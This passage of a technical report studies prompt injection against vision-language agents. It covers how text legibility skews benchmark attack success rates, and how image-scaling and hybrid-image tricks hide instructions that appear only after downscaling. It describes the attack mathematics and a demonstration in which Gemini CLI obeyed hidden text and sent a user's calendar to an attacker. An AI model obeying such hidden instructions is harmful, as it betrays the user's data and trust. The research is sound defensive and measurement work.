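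The logs limit how many of the computer-use agents' failures can be due to illegible text. When an agent made no attempt, a separate model judged from the log whether it had recognised the injection as malicious. An agent that recognised the attack must have read at least some of it. The other runs without an attempt got the label "unrecognized", which covers both agents that could not read the text and agents that read it and carried on. If every one of those runs were a case of illegible text, the attempt rate for readable injections would be the figure in the last column:

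| Model and site | Attempted | Recognised | Neither | Highest possible attempt rate for readable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7, Booking.com | 59.4% | 16.7% | 23.9% | 78% |
| Sonnet 3.5, Booking.com | 17.8% | 64.4% | 17.8% | 22% |
| Sonnet 3.5, BBC | 1.1% | 66.5% | 32.4% | 2% |

For Sonnet 3.5, illegible text therefore explains little of the low rate on either site. For Sonnet 3.7 on Booking.com, it could account for at most half of the gap between the two frameworks. These limits assume the labels are right, but the researchers checked them against human judgements only for attempts and completions, not for recognition.

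The email logs are much less informative. Sonnet 3.7 recognised the attack in fewer than 16% of email runs, so in at least 45% it neither attempted the injected task nor recognised the attack. In some of those runs the agent may have been unable to read the message, but in others it may never have opened it.

In another email experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attack in 96.67% of runs when the user asked it to reply to emails and in 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. Text size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model ran as a browser-use agent with access to the HTML and could probably read the injections in both cases. The difference may come from the task, since sending a message fits a request to reply better than a request to summarise.

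### Other benchmarks

Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *RedTeamCUA* about whether the injected text is present. In their first trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the injection, and they point out that such a failure doesn't show what the agent would do once it got there. They therefore added a setting that uses prepared actions to take the agent straight to the injected text. This sets P close to 1 in the product of probabilities, and a test that ensures the text is readable would do the same for L.

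Liao and colleagues also record attempts separately from successes. Across 864 test cases in this setting, the highest ASR was 66.2%, while attempt rates reached 92.5%. They conclude that agents often fail because they lack the skill to finish, and warn that more capable agents could be more dangerous if defences do not improve too. Sharper vision could also increase the danger by letting agents read and act on text they currently miss.

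*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on VisualWebArena, a set of working copies of websites for testing agents. It distinguishes injections that divert the agent from those that achieve the attacker's goal. The attacker can write an issue or a post but cannot add a pop-up or change the layout. Liao and colleagues impose a similar limit. In both benchmarks, the website's design determines the size of the attacker's text, so the same comment could be legible on one site and illegible on another.

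Liao and colleagues write that another benchmark, OS-Harm, runs agents in a virtual machine whose browser can still reach the live web. Live pages would make text size harder to control, because a site can change its layout between runs.

*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate phone apps. An image-editing model added injected text, styled as a real comment or review, to screenshots of ten apps. Five models took the attacker's intended action in 23.0% to 30.2% of 1,111 cases. A separate model checked the edited screenshots for faults such as cut-off text and mismatched fonts, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether the target models could read the text. They also do not report the screenshots' resolution or any resizing.

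Phone text is less likely to become illegible than text on a wide monitor, because a phone layout might be only 390 CSS pixels wide. OpenAI's published rule for GPT-4o shrinks a phone screenshot to 768 pixels wide. If GPT-4o-mini, one of the five models, follows the same rule, 14-pixel text in that layout reaches the model at about 28 pixels. The results also differ sharply with the attacker's goal. Text meant to make the agent wait succeeded in 62% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, while text meant to make it go back succeeded in 6% to 12%. Both kinds of text were added the same way, so illegibility is unlikely to explain most of that difference.

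Other features of the test could have raised or lowered its ASR. Some injected texts were fragments of only 3 to 12 characters, such as "Fan of", so a model could read them perfectly and still find no instruction. But Guo and colleagues also deliberately wrote user requests that could refer to several items on the screen, including the injected one. For some goals, a tap on that item counted as a success, so an attack could succeed even if the agent had not read the text. The researchers acknowledge that they did not run the same tasks on unaltered screenshots, which would have shown how often agents make such errors without an attack.

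A different attack with the same name, *MIRAGE* (2026), targets web agents and uses a standard set of web page screenshots. Every model therefore gets the same view of each page, but the models can still receive the screenshots at different sizes.

| Benchmark | Where the injection appears | What sets the text size | Information about failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | pop-ups, chat messages, emails | the attacker in pop-ups, the site elsewhere | attempts, completions and recognised attacks |
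| Liao and colleagues | forum posts, chat messages, shared files | mostly the site | attempts and completions, with the agent taken to the injection |
| Evtimov and colleagues | issues, posts and comments | the site | diversions and completions |
| Guo and colleagues | comments, reviews and captions in phone apps | the editing model, which imitates the app | faults in the edited image |

*WARD* (2026), a defence for web agents, comes closer to a legibility check. When its automated attacker produces a new test page, a validating model confirms that the injected text is present in both the screenshot and the processed HTML. Even if the validator can read the words in the screenshot, the target model may be unable to if it has weaker vision or receives a smaller image.

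### Evidence from published results

None of these studies shows that illegible text lowered a benchmark's published ASR, and no other documented case is known. To show this, a researcher would need to repeat a benchmark with a larger model view, find a higher ASR, and confirm with a transcription probe that the extra successes came from text the model previously couldn't read.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that deliberately vary the image. Chen and colleagues found that smaller text sharply lowered ASR for two of three models. They also halved the resolution of successful attack images and then enlarged them again, which removes detail but preserves the layout. This cut the ASR against GPT-5.5 from 47% to 4%, with smaller drops for the other two models. Neither experiment included a probe to check whether the models could still read the words, so the results don't prove that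 they couldn't. In Balakrishnan and Mendapara's test, GPT-4o reported that it could not read most of the requests in 6-pixel type, but those requests were jailbreaks, not injections.

Zhang and colleagues split very tall images into readable pages, but the ASR against GPT-5.4 mini stayed at 0%. The same attacks rarely worked as text either, so making them legible could not be expected to raise the ASR much.

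Text size may also have affected Chen and colleagues' comparison of attack methods. To represent the style of attack in *VPI-Bench*, they had a model rewrite each of the attacker's goals as a natural-language instruction. For tool calls, these instructions succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7, 9% against GPT-5.5 and 18% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their default setting fits the whole injection on one line at the top of the page, so a longer sentence gets smaller letters. On an image 1,000 pixels wide, with characters half as wide as the font size, a 100-character sentence would have a font size of 20 pixels, and a 250-character sentence 8 pixels. In their separate size test, the ASR against GPT-5.5 was 42% at 20 pixels and 5% at 8.

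If Chen and colleagues drew both kinds of injection this way and the natural-language ones were longer, the older style was at a disadvantage unrelated to its wording. They do not report the lengths. Wording probably still explains much of the gap, because their simplest injection also outperformed the older style against Gemini, 32% to 18%, and size barely affects Gemini.

Chen and colleagues were more careful about resolution in another comparison. Two older methods add noise to an image, optimised using models that accept only small images of a fixed size. Both mostly failed against current models, possibly because of the low resolution. So Chen and colleagues built a version that used newer models and larger images, and it succeeded in 0% of cases. That makes low resolution an unlikely explanation for the failures. Noise contains no text, so the result is not evidence about legibility,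 but researchers who measure a low attack success rate on a benchmark could check whether low resolution is the cause by rerunning the attack on larger images.

### Whether a low rate is still the right one

A company might object that its own agent also shrinks screenshots, so if the agent can't read the seller's pop-up, the pop-up does users no harm and 20% is the correct estimate of their risk. *SnapGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect injections in screenshots, lists rescaling, compression, low-resolution interfaces and remote desktops among the conditions agents meet in practice. A test that gave every model a perfect image would ignore those conditions.

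The objection is right about a fixed system facing a fixed attack, but an attacker who controls a pop-up can enlarge the text after a failure, or use large text from the start. Against model A, larger text could raise the ASR from 20% towards 50% without any change to the message. Someone who can only write comments has less control over text size, because the site sets the font. *Mind the Web* points out that where a site allows pictures, the attacker can put the instructions in an image, and the letters can be as large as the picture allows.

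The company's own settings may also change. Suppose 80% of its users have screens on which model A can read 95% of injections, and 20% have wide monitors on which it can read 40%. If the model obeys half of what it can read, the ASR across all users is

0.8 × 47.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 42%

A tester who used only a wide monitor would report a 20% attack success rate, which would be accurate for a fifth of the users but far too low for the rest.

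Tests can also overstate attack success. A tester may draw the injection in large letters to make it clear in the paper's figures, or run the agent in a small window because that makes its clicks more accurate. If model A could then read every injection, the measured ASR would be 50%, even if users' agents could read only 40% of such text. An unusually large pop-up may also attract more attention than a normal one, which would raise obedience as well as legibility.

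A company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs the attack success rate under its users' actual conditions, while a researcher comparing models needs to know how often each model follows injected instructions that are legible to it.

### Conditional ASR and its bias

Conditional ASR leaves out the trials in which the model could not read the injection:

conditional ASR = successful attacks on legible text ÷ trials with legible text

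In the two-model example, this gives 50% for A and 25% for B. Researchers have to identify the legible trials with a transcription probe or a similar test. If an agent takes several screenshots, the probe should cover each one that contains the injection, because text that is too small to read in the first may be readable after the agent zooms in.

Conditional ASR can overstate obedience because the legible trials are not a random sample. Text that a model can read tends to be larger, higher-contrast and more prominent, and these features may also make the model more likely to obey it. Suppose a test contains 50 large notices and 50 small footnotes. The model can read all the notices and obeys 30 of them, but it can read only 10 of the footnotes and obeys 2. The ASR is 32%, and the conditional ASR is 32 out of 60, or 53%. If the model could read every footnote and obeyed them at the same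 rate, it would obey 30 notices and 10 footnotes, for an ASR of 40%, so the ordinary ASR understates obedience here and the conditional ASR overstates it.

Researchers can reduce this bias by calculating the rate separately for notices and footnotes, then weighting each rate by that group's share of the test. Here that gives the correct 40%, but the footnote estimate is based on only ten trials.

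The bias also affects comparisons between models. Model A's 40 readable injections may be the most prominent ones, while model B's 95 include many that are easy to overlook. Part of the gap between 50% and 25% could then come from differences between the injections rather than between the models. Comparing the models only on injections that both can read removes this problem, but the result applies only to prominent text.

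A better method is to make all the injections legible before the test. Enlarging the pop-up does this but also makes it more prominent. Sending the whole screenshot at a higher resolution keeps the pop-up's share of the page the same, so a change in ASR is more likely to come from legibility. But the model then receives more visual tokens, which could affect its behaviour in other ways.

Errors in the probe can add further bias, especially when the model obeys a command instead of copying it. Suppose model A can read 40 of 100 injections and obeys 20 of those 40. If it also obeys those 20 during the probe, the tester counts only the other 20 as legible, so the measured conditional ASR is 0% instead of 50%.

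Counting every obeyed command as legible fixes that error but can cause a smaller one. Suppose instead that the probe misses 10 of the 40 legible injections at random. The model obeyed 15 of the 30 that the probe finds, so the conditional ASR is still 50%. Of the 10 missed injections, the model obeyed five and read but ignored the other five. Adding back only the obeyed ones raises the conditional ASR to 20 out of 35, or 57%. Probing with a neutral sentence avoids both errors.

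Conditional ASR is also less precise than ordinary ASR because it uses fewer trials. With 40 legible trials, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Researchers should therefore report both rates and the number of legible trials.

### What a test should report

The most useful addition would be a description of the image the model receives. For each injection, researchers can give the effective text size, along with the window size, device pixel ratio, detail setting, model version and date used to calculate it. If a commercial interface resizes the screenshot, they may not be able to see the result. They can avoid this by shrinking the screenshot to within the provider's limits, so the interface doesn't resize it, and saving the image they send.

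Without a probe, the results of an easier attack can provide a rough check. On the same set of document images, Chen and colleagues got Claude Opus 4.7 to reveal private information in 90% of cases but to make an exact tool call in only 47%. The model must have read at least part of the injected text in most of the 90%, so illegible text is unlikely to explain all the failures in the tool test. The check is rough because the two attacks used different sentences, and a longer sentence would have had smaller letters.

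Researchers should also measure how well the agent does its ordinary work with the same images. If model A cannot read a 14-pixel pop-up, it may also miss a delivery charge in 14-pixel type, so the weakness that lowers its ASR also leads to mistakes for the user. Qwen also answered ordinary questions less accurately on Liu and colleagues' coarsest pages. Ideally, the ordinary questions would require reading text the same size as the injection, because an agent can find a large "Buy" button in an image too blurred to read the small print.

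Finally, researchers can repeat the test at several text sizes and image resolutions. If ASR rises with size and then levels off, the level part estimates obedience better than the result at any single size. Zhao and colleagues used the same 300 images, questions and judging method throughout and changed only the size to which they shrank the images. Their ASR fell by an average of 41.07 percentage points when they raised the width from 64 to 128 pixels, because they had designed the text to appear only after severe shrinking. A test that covers only increasingly sharp images would miss such attacks.

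## Image-scaling attacks: text that appears only after downscaling

An image-scaling attack uses an image that shows one thing at full size and something else after software shrinks it. In a prompt injection, the shrunken copy contains the attacker's instructions. Suppose the seller replaces the pop-up with a product photo. A shopper who opens the file sees a pair of glasses, but the shrunken copy that reaches the model has an instruction written across it.

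The method is older than today's VLMs. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, made a picture that looks like a sheep to a person but turns into a wolf when an image classifier's software resizes it. Some resizing methods use only a small fraction of a large image's pixels, and an attacker who knows which ones can change only those.

The text in an image-scaling attack is fully visible only if the software uses the resizing method and output size that the attacker planned for. This makes it more fragile than the coarse letter shapes in Zhao and colleagues' textured scenes, which survive almost any kind of shrinking.

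### Sampling and aliasing

The fastest way to shrink an image is sampling, which keeps some pixels and drops the rest, for example by taking every fourth pixel of every fourth row. Sampling works well where brightness changes slowly, because the dropped pixels look much like the ones kept, but it fails on detail finer than the spacing between the kept pixels.

Under the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, a pattern needs at least two samples per repetition. With one sample every four pixels, the small image can represent only stripes that repeat every eight pixels or more. Finer stripes turn into coarser patterns that were not in the original, an effect called aliasing. The wavy bands on a striped shirt in a photograph are a common example.

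An attacker can use the same effect on purpose. Take a row of 16 pixels. Twelve are light, with a value of 240, and the third pixel in each group of four is dark, with a value of 30:

240 240 **30** 240 · 240 240 **30** 240 · 240 240 **30** 240 · 240 240 **30** 240

If the software keeps the third pixel of each group, the small row is

30 30 30 30

The downscaled row is entirely dark, although three-quarters of the original row was light. The dark pixels repeat every four pixels, which is twice the highest frequency the sampling can represent. Any group of four pixels that the attacker leaves unaltered produces a light pixel, so the attacker can draw letters one output pixel at a time.

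In a whole image, the software samples the rows as well as the columns, so the attacker has to darken only one pixel in each block of 16. This lowers the area's average brightness from 240 to about 227. From a normal distance, a person may see a light surface with slight speckling, while the model receives a dark one.

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) identified this as the root cause of image-scaling attacks, which it describes as targeted aliasing. The attacker adds fine detail to the original image at exactly the spacing the software will use to sample it.

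### How common methods weight the pixels

For each output pixel, most resizing software finds the matching position in the large image and combines the pixels around it using a resampling kernel. Adjacent positions are r pixels apart, where r is the downscaling ratio.

Nearest-neighbour scaling copies the closest source pixel. Bilinear scaling averages the surrounding 2×2 block of pixels, giving more weight to the closer ones. Bicubic scaling uses a 4×4 block, with weights that follow a cubic curve. Its outer weights are slightly negative, which keeps edges sharper.

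In the toy row, the centre of each group falls midway between the second and third pixels. The table shows each method's result for the row, and for a whole image in which one pixel in each 4 × 4 block is dark. The last line shows simple averaging, a form of antialiasing that weights every pixel equally.

| Method | Weights on the four pixels | Result for the row | Result for a whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
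| Nearest neighbour | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Bilinear | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 135 | 188 |
| Bicubic | −1/16, 9/16, 9/16, −1/16 | 122 | 174 |
| Averaging | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 188 | 227 |

The same image becomes nearly black with one scaling method and stays almost as light as before with another. An attacker who expects bilinear scaling would have to darken both middle pixels of the row, or four pixels in each block of a whole image.

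If the attacker guesses the wrong scaling method, the text can become fainter without disappearing. In this example, bilinear scaling still leaves the altered areas 52 levels darker than their surroundings, which may be enough for a model to read. Guessing the wrong output size weakens the text more, because the sample positions move and most of them miss the altered pixels. Libraries also sample at different positions, so two programs that both offer "bilinear" scaling may not use the same pixels.

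### The share of pixels that matter

Quiring and colleagues derived a limit on how many source pixels affect the result. Suppose software shrinks an image of W × H pixels by a ratio r in each direction. The small image has (W ÷ r) × (H ÷ r) pixels. If the kernel is s pixels wide, each output pixel uses s² source pixels, so the whole small image uses at most W × H × s² ÷ r² of them. Dividing by the total, W × H, gives

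share of pixels used ≤ min(1, (s ÷ r)²)

The kernel width s is 1 for nearest-neighbour, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic scaling, so the shares are 1/r², (2/r)² and (4/r)². The cap at 1 is necessary because wide kernels overlap at low ratios, so the calculation counts some pixels more than once.

| Downscaling ratio | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
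| 4 | 6.25% | 25% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 16 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.25% |

With bilinear scaling at a ratio of 8, an attacker can control the whole small image by changing one pixel in 16 of the original. Doubling the ratio divides that share by four. An attacker who supplies an image file can raise the ratio by using a larger image, but the ratio for a screenshot depends on the user's screen and the agent's settings.

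These shares are upper limits, because bilinear scaling gives a source pixel all the weight when a sample position falls exactly on it. The sheep picture is probably an example. It was 672 pixels wide and 224 high, and the classifier's software shrank it to 224 × 224. The horizontal ratio was exactly 3, so with the usual alignment, bilinear scaling keeps only the middle column of every three.

The formula assumes that the kernel stays the same width however much the image shrinks. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used libraries and found that OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the width fixed, while Pillow did so only for its nearest-neighbour method. At a scaling ratio of r, Pillow widened its bilinear kernel to 2r pixels and its bicubic kernel to 4r, so at a ratio of 8 its bicubic scaling used 32 pixels in each direction where OpenCV's used 4. With a kernel that widens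 this way, every pixel in the source image affects the result at any ratio. The researchers examined versions from 2020 or earlier, so a developer would have to check what a current version does.

### Why uneven weights still help an attacker

An attacker may be able to hide a picture even when the scaling software uses every pixel. Bicubic scaling at a ratio of 4, for example, uses them all, but gives most of the weight to the four central pixels in each 4 × 4 block. The 12 outer pixels hardly affect the result, so the attacker can leave them close to the original.

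The size of the necessary changes can be calculated. Suppose the attacker wants to shift an output pixel by D levels, and the source pixels have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The smallest total change, measured as a sum of squares, comes from changing each pixel in proportion to its weight. That sum is D² ÷ Σw². Each output pixel corresponds to r² source pixels, so the typical change per source pixel (the root mean square) is

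typical change = D ÷ (r × √Σw²)

This holds as long as the kernels of neighbouring output pixels do not overlap. For a shift of 100 levels at a ratio of 4, with sample positions midway between pixels, it gives these values:

| Method | Share of pixels used | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 6.25% | 25 levels |
| Bilinear | 25% | 50 levels |
| Bicubic | 100% | 39 levels |
| Averaging | 100% | 100 levels |

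Bicubic scaling uses four times as many pixels as bilinear scaling here, but the attacker needs to change the image less because the bicubic kernel puts more weight on the centre. The share of pixels a method uses is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how well it resists the attack. With averaging, the large image has to change as much as the small one, so the change is visible.

Overlap between kernels also makes these attacks harder. Xiao and colleagues list the weights that Pillow's bilinear method uses to shrink four pixels to two. The first output pixel takes 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 from the first three source pixels, and the second takes 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 from the last three. Both outputs use the two middle pixels, so an attacker who darkens one of these to change the first output pixel also darkens the second output pixel, and has to compensate in other source pixels.

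Like the distortion measures in the faint-text experiments, the typical change is only a rough guide to what a person would notice.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker starts with two pictures: the source image S, which people should see, and the smaller target T, which the model should receive. The aim is to find an attack image A that is as close as possible to S and that shrinks to something close to T. Xiao and colleagues state this as a constrained least-squares problem:

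minimise the sum of (A − S)² over all pixels,

subject to |scale(A) − T| ≤ ε for every pixel of the small image, and 0 ≤ A ≤ 255 for every pixel of the large one.

Here ε is the largest error the attacker will accept in the small image. The last condition keeps the values within the range that an image file can store.

This problem is much easier than finding noise that controls a neural network. Every output pixel is a fixed weighted sum of source pixels, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and standard quadratic programming works. Because the libraries resize an image in one direction and then the other, a program can solve the problem one row or column at a time.

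The calculation doesn't involve the model, so an attack image produces the same hidden picture for every model that receives images through the same resizing software. The models may, however, differ in whether they can read the text and whether they follow its instructions.

Text may also be easier to hide than a picture of an animal. Xiao and colleagues limited the error ε to 1% of the maximum pixel value, about 2.5 levels, so the downscaled image had to match the wolf almost exactly. Quiring and colleagues started with a limit of 1 level and allowed up to 50 when their program found no solution. Letters only have to differ clearly from their background to be readable, so an attacker can accept larger errors and change the original image less.

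The source image limits what the attacker can do. If S is white and T is black, the changes are as large as possible, and Xiao and colleagues note that people would notice dark dots across the white area even when a solution exists. If the two images are close in size, downscaling discards too few pixels for the disguise to work.

Any other edit made to the image before resizing, such as cropping, blurring, rotation or a colour change, can also spoil the attack. An attacker who knows about an edit can sometimes allow for it. But websites, messaging services and social media often shrink images too, as TU Braunschweig (2020) noted when it announced Quiring and colleagues' work. If the marketplace shrinks the seller's photo before displaying it, the pixels the seller chose will probably be lost before any agent sees the photo.

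### From sheep to wolf

In 2019 the attack was usually aimed at image classifiers, which were easy targets because most accepted only one small input size. Xiao and colleagues found that all nine popular models they examined had a fixed input size, often 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, a photo 1,000 pixels wide shrinks to less than a quarter of its width. Developers often didn't know about the resizing, because sample programs did it without an explicit instruction.

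Xiao and colleagues found that their attack worked on the default scaling methods of three deep-learning frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. They then tried it on commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. These services did not disclose how they resized images, but the researchers could infer the settings from the services' responses because few scaling methods and input sizes were in common use.

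For a larger test, they collected 935 photographs in 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals, and hid the same image of a sheep in each. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for every image. Azure's results varied more, but it tagged over 60% of the images as sheep with confidence above 0.9.

These figures describe what the services received. They don't show whether the images would have deceived people, because the researchers did not ask human viewers what they saw. The photographs were 800 × 600 pixels, so the services probably shrank them by a factor of only two to four. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and started working on fixes. Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

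Xiao and colleagues also displayed the sheep picture at a reduced size in several web browsers. Browsers use their own scaling methods, so a person may also see the hidden picture if a page shows the image small enough. The researchers warn that two people could open the same scanned contract on different screens and read different terms.

The harms they had in mind were mostly of two kinds. Someone could plant mislabelled pictures in a public training set that looked correct to anyone who checked it, or get a banned picture past an automated moderator that examined only a shrunken copy. They had no evidence that anyone had done either. A classifier can give a wrong answer but can't follow a written instruction, so the attack became prompt injection only when models that read text and use tools replaced classifiers.

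Xiao and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the attack, in which the attacker chooses both the original image and the target image that appears after downscaling, from a weak form, in which the attacker chooses only the target and the original can be meaningless. Quiring and colleagues set the weak form aside because people would easily detect it. Against an agent that works alone, a meaningless original might be good enough, but ordinary visible text might be too. The strong form is useful to an attacker mainly when a person or filter checks the full-size image, or a log records it.

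### A test of the explanation

If aliasing explains the attack, the hidden picture should be harder to see at higher downscaling ratios and easier to see with wider kernels. Quiring and colleagues first illustrated this by hiding a cat in another picture. With a kernel one pixel wide, the cat was invisible at a ratio of 4 but visible at 1.3. Widening the kernel to two or four pixels made the cat visible at a ratio of 4 as well.

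They then hid a picture of something else in each of 600 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They downscaled the photographs by ratios from 2 to 10 and tested whether a classifier called VGG19 recognised the hidden pictures. To test whether people noticed them, the researchers showed a selection of the photographs to 36 people and asked what they could see. The disguise counted as successful if a person named only the original subject.

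The classifier recognised the hidden picture in every attack on nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, except those on Pillow's bilinear method. There the rate was 87%, because the program could not solve the problem for every pair of pictures.

In line with the theory, participants missed most of the hidden pictures with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the scaling ratio exceeded 5, but noticed them every time with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. Pillow's wider kernels rarely stopped the attacker from producing the intended small image, but they forced the attacker to change so much of the large image that the hidden picture was visible there too.

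Antialiasing of this kind therefore helps only if a person or program inspects the original. The participants were looking for whole objects, such as animals, so the study does not show whether text would be easier or harder to spot. Its thin strokes may make it harder to see in a busy photograph, but it may be easier because people recognise even fragments of letters.

### Demonstrations on AI assistants

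Researchers turned the technique into a prompt injection in August 2025. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, a post by Kikimora Morozova and Suha Sabi Hussain of that security firm, describes successful attacks on these systems:

- Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for the command line
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's site for developers who build with its models, with a Gemini model behind it
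- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, through a separate command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

VLMs accept larger images than older classifiers did, and many no longer require a fixed size, so the attacker needs a larger image. To get a downscaling ratio of 4 from a system that shrinks images to 1,500 pixels wide, the attacker needs an image 6,000 pixels wide.

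The example in the post uses bicubic scaling. The attacker starts with a picture that has large dark areas and adjusts the highest-weighted pixels in those areas so that the background turns red when the image shrinks. The letters stay black and become readable against the red. At full size, the whole area looks dark. This is the same least-squares problem as before, with the contrast between letters and background as the target.

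Trail of Bits describes the most serious case, in which a user gives Gemini CLI an image that looks harmless. The program shrinks the image, and hidden text appears in the copy the model receives. The model then calls a tool from Zapier, a service that connects applications, and the tool sends data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The program doesn't show a preview of the image or ask for confirmation.

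Gemini CLI was connected to Zapier through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models access to outside tools. The researchers used Zapier's default configuration, which marks the tools as trusted, so Gemini CLI approved every call to them without asking the user. If it had asked, the user would have seen an unexpected calendar request and could have refused it.

The attack met all four conditions for an injection. The user introduced the text by uploading the image, downscaling made it legible, the model obeyed it, and the trusted setting let the action succeed. The attack would have failed if the model had treated text in images as data rather than instructions, even with the trusted setting on. A more cautious setting would have limited the harm if the model still obeyed.

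In the other demonstrations, too, users did not see the image the model received. Vertex AI Studio displayed the high-resolution image although the model received the downscaled one, so even a user who inspected the image carefully would have been checking the wrong version. Gemini CLI showed users neither version.

The post gives neither success rates nor the number of attempts each attack took. It also doesn't specify whether success outside the calendar case meant acting on the hidden text or merely reporting it. The demonstrations show that the attack was possible on these products in mid-2025, but they are weak evidence of how often it would work.

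The same caution applies to the claim that the text was invisible before downscaling. The Trail of Bits post shows the two versions side by side, but the researchers did not test what ordinary users notice. Quiring and colleagues' results suggest that visibility depends heavily on the scaling ratio and the kernel, and Trail of Bits does not report either for the individual products. Its researchers had to determine each system's resizing method before they could attack it, which suggests that one image would not have worked on all of them.

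SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* names the same systems and adds that other products are probably vulnerable. The article relies on Trail of Bits' account, so it is not independent confirmation. Trail of Bits says its tests showed the problem to be widespread. It also suspects that phones and other small devices may be more exposed because they more often require fixed image sizes, and suggests this as a subject for future work.

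### Google's response and later developments

Google's position is known mainly from secondhand reports. According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a news summary for investors, Google acknowledged the research but did not consider the issue a security vulnerability in the default, secure configuration. Google reasoned that users must override the default safety settings before the attack can succeed.

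This is compatible with Trail of Bits' account of the calendar case, in which automatic approval was the default in Zapier's configuration. Google could still say that it was not the default in Gemini CLI. But a user who follows Zapier's standard set-up may not realise that it turns off a safeguard in Gemini CLI.

Google's argument also covers only the last step of the attack. Asking for confirmation limits what a model following hidden instructions can do with tools, but the model still receives text the user has not seen. This happened in Vertex AI Studio without any Zapier connection. Hidden text could still distort a summary or an answer, with no tool call to alert the user.

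Google does not appear to have announced a fix for image-scaling attacks. The security fix it released for Gemini CLI on 25 July 2025, in version 0.1.14, closed a different flaw. According to SC Media, the security firm Tracebit had found that the program could run commands and send out data without showing the commands in its output.

In its statement on that flaw, Google said sandboxing was central to the program's security and that users who run it without a sandbox see a permanent red warning. Tracebit noted that the program ran without a sandbox by default. A sandbox restricts what a program can do on the user's own computer. It would not by itself have protected the calendar data, because that data left through an online service the program had permission to use.

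The research appeared at the Black Hat Europe security conference in December 2025. According to the abstract, Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the attack triggered unauthorised tool use across Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark, all of which were also named in August. The August post detailed such a case only for Gemini CLI. Like the post, the abstract includes no success rates. It also doesn't specify whether the researchers had repeated the attacks since August, so it is weak evidence that the products were still vulnerable in December.

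The talk also covered other processing that changes an input before a model receives it, including audio conversion and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots. Any such step can make the model's input differ from what a person checks, and an attacker who can predict the step may be able to hide a message in that difference.

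## How far image-scaling attacks reach, and whether they work through screenshots

The 2025 attacks on Gemini CLI and other products relied on aliasing, so the researchers had to find out how each system resized images. An attacker can also hide text as large, soft letter shapes under fine texture, which almost any resizing method will reveal if it shrinks the image enough. Both kinds of attack need a high downscaling ratio, which is easier to get with an uploaded file than with a screenshot.

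### Large letters under fine texture

Shrinking a picture has much the same effect as stepping back from it. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006) used this effect in *Hybrid images* to make pictures whose appearance changes with viewing distance. One looks like a tiger up close and a cheetah from a few metres away.

They separated each picture by spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats across the image. Whiskers and sharp edges have high frequencies, and broad patches of shade have low ones. A hybrid image H combines the low frequencies of one picture, I₁, with the high frequencies of another, I₂:

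H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

G₁ and G₂ are low-pass filters, so 1 − G₂ keeps only the high frequencies. The multiplication applies to the pictures' frequencies, not their pixels. In one example, G₁ cuts off at 16 repetitions across the image and G₂ at 48. Up close, the viewer follows the sharp edges and takes the soft shapes for shadow or noise. The eye can't resolve those edges from farther away, so the viewer sees the picture formed by the soft shapes.

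Brady and Oliva note that the interpretation of these images also changes with resolution. An image n pixels wide can hold at most n ÷ 2 repetitions of a pattern across its width, so a 512-pixel image can hold 256 and a 64-pixel copy only 32. With cut-offs of 16 repetitions for the coarse picture and 48 for the fine one, shrinking to 64 pixels removes nearly all of the fine picture and keeps nearly all of the coarse one. A 128-pixel copy can hold 64 repetitions, so some of the fine picture survives and may still hide the coarse one.

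Antialiasing removes detail that is too fine for the small image. In an aliasing attack, this removes the message, which is hidden in that detail. A hybrid image uses fine texture to hide the letters, so antialiasing removes the texture and leaves the letters. Careful resizing may even make the hidden text easier to read, because cruder sampling would turn some of the texture into false patterns on top of the letters. Zhao and colleagues tried area averaging, a form of antialiasing, as a defence against their textured scenes. The attack succeeded on 67 of 100 images with the defence and 68 without it.

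| | Aliasing | Scale-dependent perception |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the message | pixels to which the kernel gives most weight | large, soft letter shapes |
| What hides it at full size | the pixels around them | fine texture |
| What the attacker must predict | the kernel, output size and sample positions | roughly how much the image will shrink |
| Effect of antialiasing | weakens the text, or forces changes that people can see | removes the texture and leaves the text |

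Soft letters take up a lot of room. Oliva and colleagues cite research showing that noise hides letters best when it repeats about three times per letter, which suggests that readers rely on detail of about that size. An image 64 pixels wide can fit 32 repetitions across, or about ten letters per line. That is enough for a command of a few words but not for a long web address. If the model receives a larger image, the message can be longer.

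### Who can read the text at full size

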